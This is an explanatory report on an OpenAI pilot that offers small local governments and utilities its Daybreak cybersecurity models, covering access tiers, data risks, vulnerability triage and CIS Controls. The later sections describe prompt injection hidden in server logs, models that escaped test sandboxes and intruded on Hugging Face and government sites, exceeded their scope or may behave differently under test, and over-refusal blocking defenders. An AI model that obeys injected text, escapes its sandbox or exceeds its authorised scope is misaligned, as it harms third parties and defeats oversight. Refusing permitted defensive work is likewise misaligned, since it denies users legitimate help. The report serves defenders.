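The July attacks are also the basis of the main objection to OpenAI's approach. Small utilities often lose control of their equipment because of exposed devices and default passwords, and nobody needs a frontier model to find or fix those. Christopher Hills, a strategist at the security company BeyondTrust, told SecureWorld that replacing default passwords takes discipline more than investment. Some operators avoid the problem by keeping remote-access technology out of their systems. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had done this because securing the technology would take too much time, money and expertise.

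Defenders of the AI approach reply that AI makes these old weaknesses easier to exploit too. The agencies behind the August 19 advisory said that AI dramatically reduces the skill and time attackers need to develop working attacks on controllers. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, the chief executive of the security company iCounter, said that a small utility may have a single IT employee who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers, while attackers' costs keep falling. Small waterworks that were once not worth a skilled attacker's time may now be worth attacking with automated scripts.

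The reply is persuasive about attacking the devices but less so about finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that the attackers in the Siemens campaign located exposed controllers with Censys and ZoomEye, existing services that scan the internet and list what is connected to it. Finding exposed controllers was therefore already easy. AI saved the attackers work at the next stage, when they needed scripts that could communicate with a particular controller.

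Defenders can search the same listings, but they may miss some of their own equipment. CISA warned that operators, suppliers or contractors had installed cellular modems that do not appear in a utility's records or routine scans. An AI model that reviews the utility's documented configurations would also miss them. An employee who checks the cellular bills or visits the pumping stations might find them sooner.

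Contractors configure the controllers for many small and medium-sized utilities, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some use default or weak passwords. The FBI and EPA noticed similar network setups at several victims and warned that an attacker who gets into one customer's system could get into others the same way. A contractor who corrects a standard setup could also protect dozens of towns, including some that have never heard of the pilot.

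## The models and tools, and who may use them

The pilot gives participants access to Daybreak, which combines OpenAI's language models with software that lets the models work on code and computer systems. A county could use it to search the code of its payroll system or permit website for flaws. Neither OpenAI nor CIS has said whether participants will get Daybreak Blue or the more permissive Daybreak Red.

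### What Daybreak consists of

OpenAI presents Codex as the part of Daybreak that connects code, tools, tests and human review. If an employee asks Codex to check a county's property tax website, its language model can open the site's files, follow an account number from one file to the next, run a test and use the result to decide where to look next. With an ordinary chatbot, the employee would have to find each file and paste it in.

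Codex Security is an add-on that investigates possible vulnerabilities, tests whether they are real, prepares fixes and writes reports. According to CyberMaterial, the tool's research preview dates from March 2026, and OpenAI released an updated version in June. OpenAI's design also includes a shared file, SECURITY.md, which records what systems an organization has, who is responsible for them and what earlier investigations found, so later checks can focus on changes and unresolved risks. The file would help a county whose only programmer has retired, but it would be just as useful to an intruder.

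### How the two levels came about

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its coming models might be able to help with complex intrusions, and said it was preparing a program for vetted users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The program, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026. According to Willison (2026), users who verified their identity with a photo of a government ID met fewer obstacles when using the models for security work. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to be more permissive. Daybreak followed in May. Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* lists its three options: the ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialists. OpenAI introduced Blue and Red on August 10.

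### What Blue and Red allow

OpenAI limits security work in its ordinary models in two ways. A screening system blocks requests that look dangerous, and OpenAI trains the models to refuse some of the requests that get through. Daybreak Blue removes the screening system but keeps the model's refusals, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Red offers different models, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to perform better at certain specialized tasks.

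The screening can interfere with routine defensive work. In an example from OpenAI, a user gives the ordinary GPT-5.5 the public description of a known flaw and asks for code that demonstrates it, which would help check whether a repair worked. OpenAI's system flags the conversation as a possible security risk and suggests applying for Trusted Access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into such refusals, both with OpenAI's models and with others.

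| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Security models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber and, for selected customers at first, GPT-6 Cyber |
| Intended work | Finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Advanced vulnerability research, proving that attackers could exploit a flaw, simulated attacks |
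| Advanced requests completed in OpenAI's August test | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |
| Controls on users | Identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use, legal attestations | The same, with further checks for GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue's low 2% result comes from a test that OpenAI built from the kinds of request its general-purpose models are most likely to refuse, including combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login, and turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. The result does not measure how often Blue refuses to review a county's code or explain a suspicious log entry.

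In another OpenAI test, models earned points for finding serious flaws, demonstrating them and writing good reports. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. A county technician who has to persuade a software supplier to fix a flaw may need a clear report more than a sophisticated attack. OpenAI's results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, which reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber won every comparison.

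OpenAI's August announcement gives a single list of user controls for both levels, so applicants can't tell from it how much stricter the vetting for Red is. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual account holders to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that prevents anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone. The company recommends Blue to most defenders and invites teams to request Red if their authorized work includes advanced vulnerability research, writing exploits or simulating attacks.

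### What a county could do with each

OpenAI promises pilot participants "Daybreak access" without naming a level. Blue seems more likely for most of them, since OpenAI recommends it as a starting point. A few participants with experienced security teams might get Red.

With Blue, a county could have the model read the code of its property tax website, look through the logs after a suspicious login, examine a malicious email attachment and check whether a patch had worked. With Red, it could also ask the model to attack the website as a criminal would, for example by combining two minor flaws to take over an administrator's account. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that customers can't use GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for weak points in live systems. OpenAI's announcement suggests they can, because it gives tests of live systems as an example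 of what GPT-5.6 Sol refuses and presents GPT-5.6-Cyber as the remedy.

The choice affects one of the pilot's main promises, to help participants validate findings. Some validation requires only an ordinary login to a test copy of the site. But sometimes only a working attack can show that a flaw is dangerous, and OpenAI lists "exploit validation" under Red. A county with Blue could therefore have an alarming finding that it can't confirm without help.

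A security company could provide that help. Since June, OpenAI has let approved companies use its models on their customers' behalf. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the approved company keeps access to the model, agrees with the customer on what to test, and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include logging and human oversight. This arrangement would suit a town with no one qualified to use Red. CIS's own red team could in principle do the same for pilot participants, although neither CIS nor OpenAI has said that it will.

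Testers need the system owner's permission. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that before June, approved organizations had mainly used the models on systems they owned or were authorized to test. If a county's tax website runs on a supplier's servers, the county alone probably can't authorize a test of it.

### Why OpenAI restricts access

A county technician and a thief might make the same request, such as for code that tests whether someone can get past a particular login page. The code would help either of them, and the model has no reliable way to check who owns the page. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Daybreak to Counter Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that when OpenAI launched Daybreak, it gave this potential for misuse as the reason for pairing wider capabilities with verification and safeguards. Vetting users lets OpenAI take into account who is asking.

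OpenAI also worries about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that attackers could use the technique to transfer a model's hacking skills to a new model without the original's safeguards. This gives the company a reason to care about the security of even a small town's account, since someone who stole the login could both misuse the model directly and collect its answers to train another.

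Some security researchers complained that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can remove the guardrails from open-weight models, according to a TechCrunch report summarized by The Vanguard USA. In one OpenAI test of attacks on remote systems, GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

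Refusals have also hindered the response to a real emergency. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the summer's intrusion. Goller credited Blue with solving this problem, but cautioned against treating a model's guardrails as the main defense.

OpenAI has responded to the complaint by offering more permissive models to people it has vetted for Red. It acknowledges that GPT-5.5-Cyber persistently refused researchers' requests. In OpenAI's August test, that model completed 57.3% of the advanced requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, a large improvement for anyone who can get access to it.

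That helps a professional researcher more than a town technician who would not qualify for Red. The technician could try an open-weight model instead, but would need suitable hardware and enough expertise to check the results. The technician would also lose OpenAI's monitoring. But the technician's most urgent jobs are probably installing updates and removing default passwords, and Blue's limits shouldn't prevent the model from helping with either.

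### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber, a more powerful security model, on November 5, two months after announcing the pilot. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a tool for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within limits researchers set. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra and has found serious flaws in widely used open-source software. Selected Red customers got it first, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that other Red customers would follow in the coming weeks. Pilot participants with Blue would not get it.

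OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, the rating means that the model can find unknown flaws of any severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks without human help. GPT-5.6-Cyber had a "High" rating.

GPT-6 Cyber still misses many flaws. On a new OpenAI test of website security, it found 40.3% of the flaws present, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The test sites may have been harder than a typical county's, but a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a website is safe.

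OpenAI added safeguards with the release. It requires further identity and account checks. By default, it accepts requests from other software only if they come from approved networks. It also monitors whether the model's actions match what the user has permission to do, looks for signs of stolen logins, and blocks some high-risk requests. Riskier work requires more frequent check-ins with OpenAI.

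One of OpenAI's safeguards limits requests that could do severe harm to critical infrastructure and essential services. This could cause trouble for water systems, because a utility that wants to know whether an outsider could stop its pumps has to ask about this kind of harm. In June, ITPro reported that OpenAI planned to work directly with eligible infrastructure operators, including those that run government networks, on safeguards tailored to them. The pilot would be a good place to try such safeguards, because it includes water systems and people who could check that a request is legitimate.

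OpenAI has also worked with Dragos, which ran Red models in a controlled laboratory to test OpenAI's safeguards against increasingly dangerous requests. The requests began with mapping a network and progressed to extracting sensitive data and operating devices without permission. OpenAI refined the safeguards afterward.

The laboratory included a mock power plant. Dragos's chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, said that a model with almost no information about the plant told its industrial equipment apart from its ordinary computers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The model then found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage data from protective relays, which cut the power when something goes wrong. The flaws exposed the relays' settings and the rules for tripping circuit breakers.

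This is encouraging evidence that the models can handle operational technology as well as websites, but it comes from a laboratory, where a failed test doesn't cut off anyone's water or electricity. In November, OpenAI was still looking for infrastructure operators and national laboratories to help evaluate AI-assisted testing of industrial systems, so it would be premature for a small utility to let a model test live pump controllers.

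### Sharing code, settings and logs

To get much out of Daybreak, a government has to give OpenAI's models access to information it normally keeps private. Code and settings can reveal how to break into its systems. Logs may contain residents' names, addresses and account numbers, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be more useful to an attacker than any of these. A security company that runs the tests for the government would see much of the same material.

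Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that people may still review chats from a consumer ChatGPT account after the user turns off training, for example to check for possible abuse. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, but can keep some chats for legal or security reasons. A county's contract may have different terms from a consumer account, so the county should settle them before it uploads anything.

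The terms can also change. People who use Daybreak through personal accounts must turn on a security setting that automatically excludes their conversations from training. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI told these users by email that from November 29 it would train on their Daybreak Blue sessions anyway, to improve its safeguards against misuse. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* that security researchers objected because such sessions often contain unpublished flaws in their clients' systems.

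OpenAI then promised a separate way to opt out. By November 5 it was telling customers they could continue to keep their Daybreak use out of training, according to a CyberScoop report summarized by The Vanguard USA. Cornelißen adds that OpenAI can still use conversations for safety purposes if a safety check flags them. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not explained whether it would filter out unrepaired flaws, how long it would keep the material or whether people would read it. The emails did not mention Red.

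Business and enterprise accounts were exempt from the start, so a county with an organizational account should not be affected. A town whose only technician signs up with a personal account is at greater risk. OpenAI also told individuals that on November 20 they would lose Blue access through the API, the connection that other software uses to reach a model. A technician's own scanning script would still run after that date, but the model would start giving it the usual refusals. CIS could avoid both problems by requiring organizational accounts for the pilot.

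Public-records laws let residents and journalists request documents from American state and local governments, which might include an employee's conversations with a model and the reports it produces. Many states exempt information that would help someone attack a computer system, but the exemptions vary. A county might be able to withhold a description of an open flaw but still have to release the rest of a report. Governments also have to keep certain records for set periods, so an employee who deletes old conversations to protect confidential information could break the law. Participants would do well to ask their lawyers about these laws before the first scan, especially as CIS plans to publish what it learns.

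### Instructions hidden in the material

A model that reads a county's files may come across text that an attacker wrote for it. For example, web server logs record some of what each visitor's browser sends, so an attacker can put a sentence in them without breaking in. If the sentence is a command to ignore a certain address or send a file somewhere, the model may treat it as an instruction from the user. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

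The Hacker News describes it as a persistent problem for language models. OpenAI trains against it with GPT-Red, a model that attacks its other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt and repeatedly adjusts its approach based on the responses, with a goal such as getting the target to upload sensitive data. OpenAI reports that this training made GPT-5.6 much more robust, but the model can still fail, and attackers can easily keep trying.

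A county can limit the damage from a tricked model by restricting what the model can do. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the open internet or sensitive live systems. A model tricked there has nowhere to send the county's data. It could still leave something important out of its report, so an employee should also check some of the original logs.

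### Actions beyond the permitted scope

A model can also exceed its permission without being tricked by an outsider, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a test environment and intruded on Hugging Face in the summer. Shivam reported in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that one of these models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI made available through Blue a few weeks later. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

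OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after the incident and again in late September, The Insider reported. The second pause came after a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that OpenAI couldn't establish the exact route but found and fixed several weaknesses. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, using stored copies of web pages instead of direct internet access. It also apologized after models in training and testing gained unintended access to Australian government websites. These events occurred in OpenAI's own research, not in customers' use of Daybreak, but public officials may reasonably want to know about them before they let a model into their networks.

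The newer models seem much better at staying within their authorized scope. OpenAI built a test that resembled the Hugging Face incident and included a service that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its scope in 5.51% of runs, or about one in 18. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, or about one in 1,400, and in none when OpenAI also gave it safety instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which pilot participants are more likely to use, also stays within its scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

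These results probably overstate how reliable GPT-6 Cyber would be in a real county network. Its training included a simulation of the same incident, so the test may have been familiar. OpenAI is also concerned that models may recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI's engineers improved Astra's behavior, but the company acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor.

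Customers have some control over this risk. Codex has a full-access mode and an auto-review mode, and OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use auto-review. Before the model takes an action that needs special permission, auto-review checks it and can block it if it looks destructive. Customers can also specify which systems the model may access. OpenAI recommends testing the sandbox regularly. In its own controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models escaped from isolated environments, and OpenAI used the results to strengthen its defenses.

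Someone still has to choose these settings correctly. Small governments often share servers with neighboring towns or rent space from a supplier, so one wrong address on the list of permitted systems could send a test into another organization's network. A sensible first task for the people providing the pilot's hands-on help would be to draw up that list with each participant and check who owns every system on it.

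## From a suspected weakness to a working fix

CIS and OpenAI expect pilot participants to validate findings and get the real vulnerabilities fixed, but neither has published a procedure for doing so. The closest is the Defense Factory, a method OpenAI developed for its own systems and described publicly the week it announced the pilot. It suits an organization that holds its own code and employs people who can change it. A small government could use it on perhaps one or two of its systems.

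### How the Defense Factory works

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a Defense Factory as a continuous operation in which AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) find vulnerabilities and prepare fixes. The agents work with an organization's existing scanners and task lists. They follow "skills", written instructions for recurring jobs such as checking a finding. They test attacks and repairs in temporary copies of the organization's software, and OpenAI discards each copy after use so one test can't affect the next.

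The method grew out of an emergency effort in which OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to examine over 100 service areas. They started with small batches of findings that people reviewed, and gave agents more of the work as the results improved. OpenAI has since released the Defense Factory as a preview product. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*, users can connect it to code hosted on GitHub or use a desktop app to scan files on their own computers.

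This invented example shows what the method would involve for a small county government. Years ago, an employee built the county's website for paying water bills. The county buys its payroll, tax and permit software from suppliers, and a contractor set up the controllers that run its pumps. One technician has four hours a week for security. The first scans and reviews produce 60 findings: 32 about the website, 20 about the purchased software and 8 about the pump controllers.

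### Inventory

The work begins with a list of the county's systems and who is responsible for them. OpenAI's agents compare equipment and cloud records, configuration files and lists of owners. They link each system that outsiders can reach to its code and owner, and note any gaps in the records. The technician then checks whether the list is right and decides which systems the model may examine.

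This step fails when the records are wrong or incomplete. The cellular modems that CISA warned about after the July attacks may not be in any record, so an agent would have nothing to compare. Departments also buy online services without telling the technician. The parks office, for example, may have been taking campsite bookings and card payments through a site that nobody else in the county knows about.

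The county shouldn't wait for a perfect inventory before fixing anything. OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of its effort, while people were still mapping its systems. If the technician already knows that a pump controller has no password, they can set one without an inventory.

### Discovery

To search for vulnerabilities, the model needs the inventory, the source code, the county's security rules and a threat model. A threat model is a short description of how outsiders can reach a system, which users it trusts and what it protects. For the billing website, it would cover the payment page, the staff login and the database of bank details. Codex Security drafts the threat model from the code, but the technician should correct it, because the code may not show that the staff login also opens the tax records.

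The model then looks for a path from something an attacker controls, such as the account number in a web address, to something the attacker should not reach. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* for Codex Security, a first scan can take several hours, or several days for a large collection of code. OpenAI recommends also keeping conventional code scanners, since they check for a broad set of known patterns the same way every time. The county's 20 findings about purchased software come from another kind of conventional scanner, which compares version numbers with lists of known flaws.

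A scan can miss real flaws or report ones that don't exist. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) describes "triage fatigue" among open-source maintainers, who have to sort through a flood of reports, some of them plausible but made up by AI. In March 2026, HackerOne paused a program that paid people for reporting flaws in open-source software, because maintainers couldn't keep up with the discoveries. A single scan could produce more reports than a county with one technician can handle.

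OpenAI advises organizations to begin with read-only scans and expand automation gradually, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). This protects the county's systems from a mistaken repair but does not shorten the list of findings.

### Validation

Codex first checks a finding by reading the code without running it, a process OpenAI calls triage. OpenAI's *Triage a backlog* explains that the model treats each finding as an unproven claim and looks for evidence on both sides. It then gives one of three verdicts:

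- "Confirmed" means the code shows that an attacker could reach the flaw. For example, the billing website never checks whose bill it is displaying.
- "Not actionable" means the code rules the claim out, perhaps because the flaw is in a page the county no longer publishes.
- "Needs review" means the code can't settle the question. If a landlord can open a tenant's water bill, that could be a flaw or a service the county meant to offer, and only someone at the county would know.

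Codex also ranks the findings that need attention by how easily an attacker could exploit them. The ranking applies only within each batch, so the top finding may still be minor. OpenAI's own early severity labels were too broad and varied with the wording of the agents' instructions. Its staff improved them by recording which priorities human reviewers would have chosen, and why.

Running the software gives stronger evidence. After a person reviews the commands an agent plans to use, the agent starts a temporary copy of the website and tries the attack on it. In the Defense Factory, a vulnerability counts as validated only if the agent reproduced it this way.

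A failed attack on the copy doesn't prove that the website is safe. The copy might lack the payment service or part of the database, and the attack could fail for that reason. OpenAI ran into this problem and had to add missing components and correct differences in settings before it could tell whether a finding did not reproduce or the test had not run properly. This would probably be harder with an old website that has no instructions for rebuilding it.

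OpenAI's results suggest roughly how many of the county's findings would be confirmed. Its agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5%, and the false-positive rate after this testing was 0.81%. If 37% of the county's findings were duplicates, 38 would be left, including 20 about the website. Testing would then reproduce about four of those 20. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it removed duplicates before calculating the 19.5%. If it didn't, the number of reproduced website findings would be closer to six.

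The technician can't run copies of the purchased software or the pump controllers, and instead checks version numbers, suppliers' notices and settings. In the example, these checks show that four of the software findings and two of the controller findings are real.

| Invented county | Billing website | Purchased software | Pump controllers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 32 | 20 | 8 | 60 |
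| Left after merging duplicates | 20 | 13 | 5 | 38 |
| Shown to be real | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| County can fix itself | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Only the overall share of duplicates and the number of real flaws on the website, four, follow OpenAI's rates. A real county could get quite different results because OpenAI pooled reports from many sources, which tends to produce duplicates, and had engineers who knew how to get its software running in a test environment.

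### The technician's time

If the technician spends 30 minutes on each finding, 60 findings take 30 hours. At four hours a week, that is seven and a half weeks before anyone repairs anything.

Merging duplicates first would reduce the total to 19 hours, or a little under five weeks. This works only if the merging is reliable, and OpenAI stopped sending findings to its teams until its agents got better at it. The standard triage tool returns a separate result for every finding, duplicates included, so that users can trace each one to its source.

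The technician could also start at the top of the ranking. At eight findings a week, the first ten would take just over a week, or five hours of work, and a good ranking would put most of the dangerous ones among them. But the technician can handle only about 35 findings a month, so if each monthly scan produced 50 new ones, the backlog would never clear.

Help Net Security reported a more encouraging example from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. ChatGPT needed about a quarter of an hour to find 13 security problems on Brockman's own website, then worked on them for another hour. But the owner of a personal website can approve any change immediately, and a broken page does little harm. A county has to consider whether residents can still pay their bills, and it may need permission from a supplier or another department. AI can make searching for flaws and drafting fixes much faster without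 shortening those steps.

### Assignment to an owner

A validated finding then has to reach someone who can fix it. In the Defense Factory, agents compare the finding with ownership records, messages and past tasks, then propose a named owner and give their evidence. People handle the unclear cases. After OpenAI organized its records for this purpose, teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments.

Routing is less of a problem for the county, because the technician can sort ten real vulnerabilities by hand in a few minutes. The technician is responsible for the website, a supplier for the payroll system, and the water superintendent and the contractor for the pumps. Getting those people to act is harder. OpenAI writes of this step that "Assignment is not acknowledgment." A supplier's help desk may close the county's report without reading it, and the contractor may answer that the contract doesn't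 cover the work.

Sometimes the affected system has no owner. The employee who built the billing website may have retired, leaving a technician who can restart it but not change it. A county manager then has to decide whether to pay a programmer, replace the website or accept the risk, and a model can't make that decision.

### Remediation

To fix a flaw in the website, Codex writes a small change to the code and a test that will fail if the flaw returns, but it does not apply the change itself. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* tells users to read every changed file and reject broad rewrites, unrelated tidying and anything that weakens another protection. OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin* suggests telling the model in advance not to change anything beyond the finding.

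OpenAI's agents wrote all the patches in its emergency effort, and OpenAI later reversed only 0.53% of the fixes. That is a very good result, but OpenAI had engineers who could recognize a bad patch before using it. The county's technician may not know the programming language the website is written in. The model can explain its patch in plain English, but if the patch is based on a mistake about how the website works, the explanation will probably repeat that mistake. Someone else should read the patch, which would be a good use of the pilot's hands-on help.

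Many repairs don't involve writing code. One of the county's four real problems in purchased software is an old version, which the technician can fix by installing an update the supplier has already released. The other three need fixes from the suppliers. Until those arrive, the county can switch off an affected feature or allow access only from its own network.

### Checking that the fix holds

After the technician applies a patch, Codex repeats the original attack, tries close variations and checks that normal use still works. For the water bills, it would try several ways to open a neighbor's bill and then confirm that residents can still see their own. Codex leaves the finding open until a person reviews the results and decides to close it.

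OpenAI found that some fixes its engineers had accepted into the code had not yet reached all the computers running it. The same could happen in the county if the website ran on two servers and the technician updated only one. Some visitors would still get the vulnerable version, even though every test on the copy had passed. OpenAI responded by expanding its checks of running systems. It did not let agents reopen findings automatically, because it was still working out how to allow for normal delays in installing fixes.

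The county needs no special system to check four fixes. The technician can log in to the live website with one test account and try to open a second test account's bill. The check is worth repeating after any major repair, because restoring the website from a backup made before the fix would also restore the flaw. The technician should also record the fix in SECURITY.md.

### What the CIS Controls put first

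CIS expects the pilot to bring participants closer to the CIS Controls, which cover much more than flaws in code. The current version, 8.1, has 153 measures, called safeguards, grouped under 18 Controls. CIS was still publishing guides to this version in November 2026.

CIS divides the safeguards into three cumulative implementation groups to help organizations decide how many they need. Implementation Group 1 (IG1), which covers essential cyber hygiene, contains 56 safeguards. CIS intends it for organizations with little security expertise that mostly use off-the-shelf products and need protection against common, untargeted attacks. IG2 adds 74 safeguards for organizations whose departments face different risks, and IG3 adds another 23 for those with security specialists and sensitive data. CIS recommends that every organization start with IG1.

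None of the 56 safeguards in IG1 requires anyone to review source code. The safeguards include keeping records of devices, software and accounts, using a different password for each system, and disabling unused accounts. Remote access and administrator accounts need multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The county must back up its data automatically at least once a week and keep a separate copy that an intruder in its network can't reach. Eight of the 56 concern staff training, such as teaching employees to recognize fraudulent emails.

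Automated vulnerability scans first appear in IG2, as do all the basic measures for organizations that write their own software, including a process for handling reported flaws. Code analysis tools belong to IG3. In CIS's ordering, much of the Defense Factory's work therefore comes after essential cyber hygiene. A county that spent its four hours a week reviewing code while administrators logged in without multi-factor authentication would be working in the wrong order.

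The ordering is less clear for a county that has built its own billing website. The county has several departments with different risks, and the website may hold residents' bank details, so IG2 is probably the right goal. CIS designed IG1 for people with limited expertise, and AI may reduce the expertise needed to scan code. If small participants in the pilot can find and fix serious flaws without neglecting the basics, CIS would have a reason to recommend code scanning earlier.

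The Controls can help the county decide which of its ten real vulnerabilities to fix first, although they rank general measures rather than individual flaws. One pump controller accepts connections from the internet and has no password. It should come first, because IG1 covers default accounts, unique passwords and remote logins, and intruders had just used this kind of weakness against other utilities. The flaw that exposes water bills should come soon after, because the technician can fix it and has shown that attackers could exploit it. Postponing that repair until every employee had completed security training would make little sense.

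IG1 also requires a written process for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix, with a review at least once a month. The county would hold its first review before the technician had finished checking the original 60 findings, so the technician should bring the most urgent ones to that meeting.

AI can help with the basics too. A model could compare the list of active accounts with a list of current employees, or draft the rules for handling a lost laptop. Someone still has to disable the outdated accounts and buy the backup storage. A manager may also have to deal with employees who resist multi-factor authentication, especially if it means using their own phones.

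### When a supplier holds the code

Governments seldom have the source code of the software they run. When a county licenses a payroll system, for example, the supplier keeps the code. Many suppliers also run the software on their own servers, so the county has no copy to test. OpenAI's triage tool needs access to the source code, and connecting it to a list of reported flaws is not enough. The county therefore can't carry out the Defense Factory's central steps for most of its software.

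The technician can still have a model read the suppliers' security notices, work out which apply to the product versions the county uses, and suggest safer settings. This is useful, and much of it requires no special security model. But if the flaw is in the product itself, usually only the supplier can fix it.

Even a national agency may depend on a supplier in this way. CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. OpenAI reports that researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems, and that MikroTik then released the fixes. A supplier would give less weight to a county's report than to one from CERT Polska, and the county would probably have less evidence to include.

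A county can seek better terms when it next signs a software contract. IG2 includes writing security requirements into supplier contracts, such as a duty to notify customers of an incident. The county could also ask for permission to test the product and a deadline for repairing serious flaws. These terms would not cover software under an existing contract, which may have years left to run.

CIS could help by combining participants' reports. If ten counties in the pilot use the same permit software, one well-documented report on behalf of all ten would be harder for the supplier to ignore than ten separate help desk calls. The supplier's fix would also protect customers that have never scanned anything. CIS has not announced such an arrangement.

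### Pumps that have to keep running

The pump controllers are even harder to fix, because the technician can't, as with the billing website, restart a pump at midnight and restore the old version if something goes wrong. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) treats such equipment separately because of its particular performance, reliability and safety requirements.

The county may also need the supplier's consent to change its own equipment. CIS explains that suppliers of industrial systems test particular combinations of hardware and software and often guarantee their performance. Adding a simple security control or making a minor change to the settings can void that guarantee. In a workbook for applying the Controls to these systems, CIS (2026) warns that even small changes can disrupt operations.

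Validation is also a problem, because an agent needs a copy of the system that it can safely break. Copying a website is fairly cheap. To copy a pumping station, the county would need a spare controller with the same software and something to simulate the pump and tank. Few small utilities are likely to have this equipment. Without it, the technician can inspect the settings and version number but can't safely find out what an attack would do.

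Ordinary security advice can even be harmful here. One IG1 safeguard locks an unattended computer within 15 minutes. That is sensible in a payroll office, but locking a screen where an operator watches for alarms could delay the response to a failing pump. A model with information about the CIS Controls but not about the control room might recommend the lock anyway. CIS adapts the Controls for industrial systems partly to avoid such mistakes.

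The safest remedy is often to leave the controller alone and restrict what can reach it. Many controllers can't run ordinary security software, so CIS emphasizes separating industrial equipment from office networks and controlling remote connections. In the example, the county checks with the contractor, then changes the modem's settings to take the exposed controller off the open internet. It also has the contractor set a password, and someone stays at the station in case the pump stops.

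The other real finding is a flaw in the controller's built-in software. The manufacturer has an update, but installing it means stopping the pump. The county waits for the next planned maintenance and limits connections to the controller in the meantime. An attacker who got past those limits could still use the flaw, so the finding should stay open until the contractor installs the update.

### What training and hands-on help can supply

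OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* has a six-week plan for getting started. It calls for an executive sponsor and a delivery lead, and divides the work among security staff, application teams and the platform teams that run the underlying computers. It also recommends postponing less important projects to free up people. In the county, one technician would fill nearly all of these roles, and the postponed projects might include repairing the sheriff's email.

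Training can teach the technician to limit a scan to the right systems, recognize when a test has failed to run and give the model better instructions. But unless a manager frees up more time, training comes out of the same four hours a week. A two-hour class every week would then halve the time available for findings for a month, if the class ran that long.

Hands-on help would save more time at the start. An experienced full-time helper could review the 38 distinct findings in about half a week, at the same 30 minutes each. The helper could also build the test copy of the website, read the four patches and write the reports to suppliers. The technician would still have to answer questions about how the county works and learn enough to continue after the helper left.

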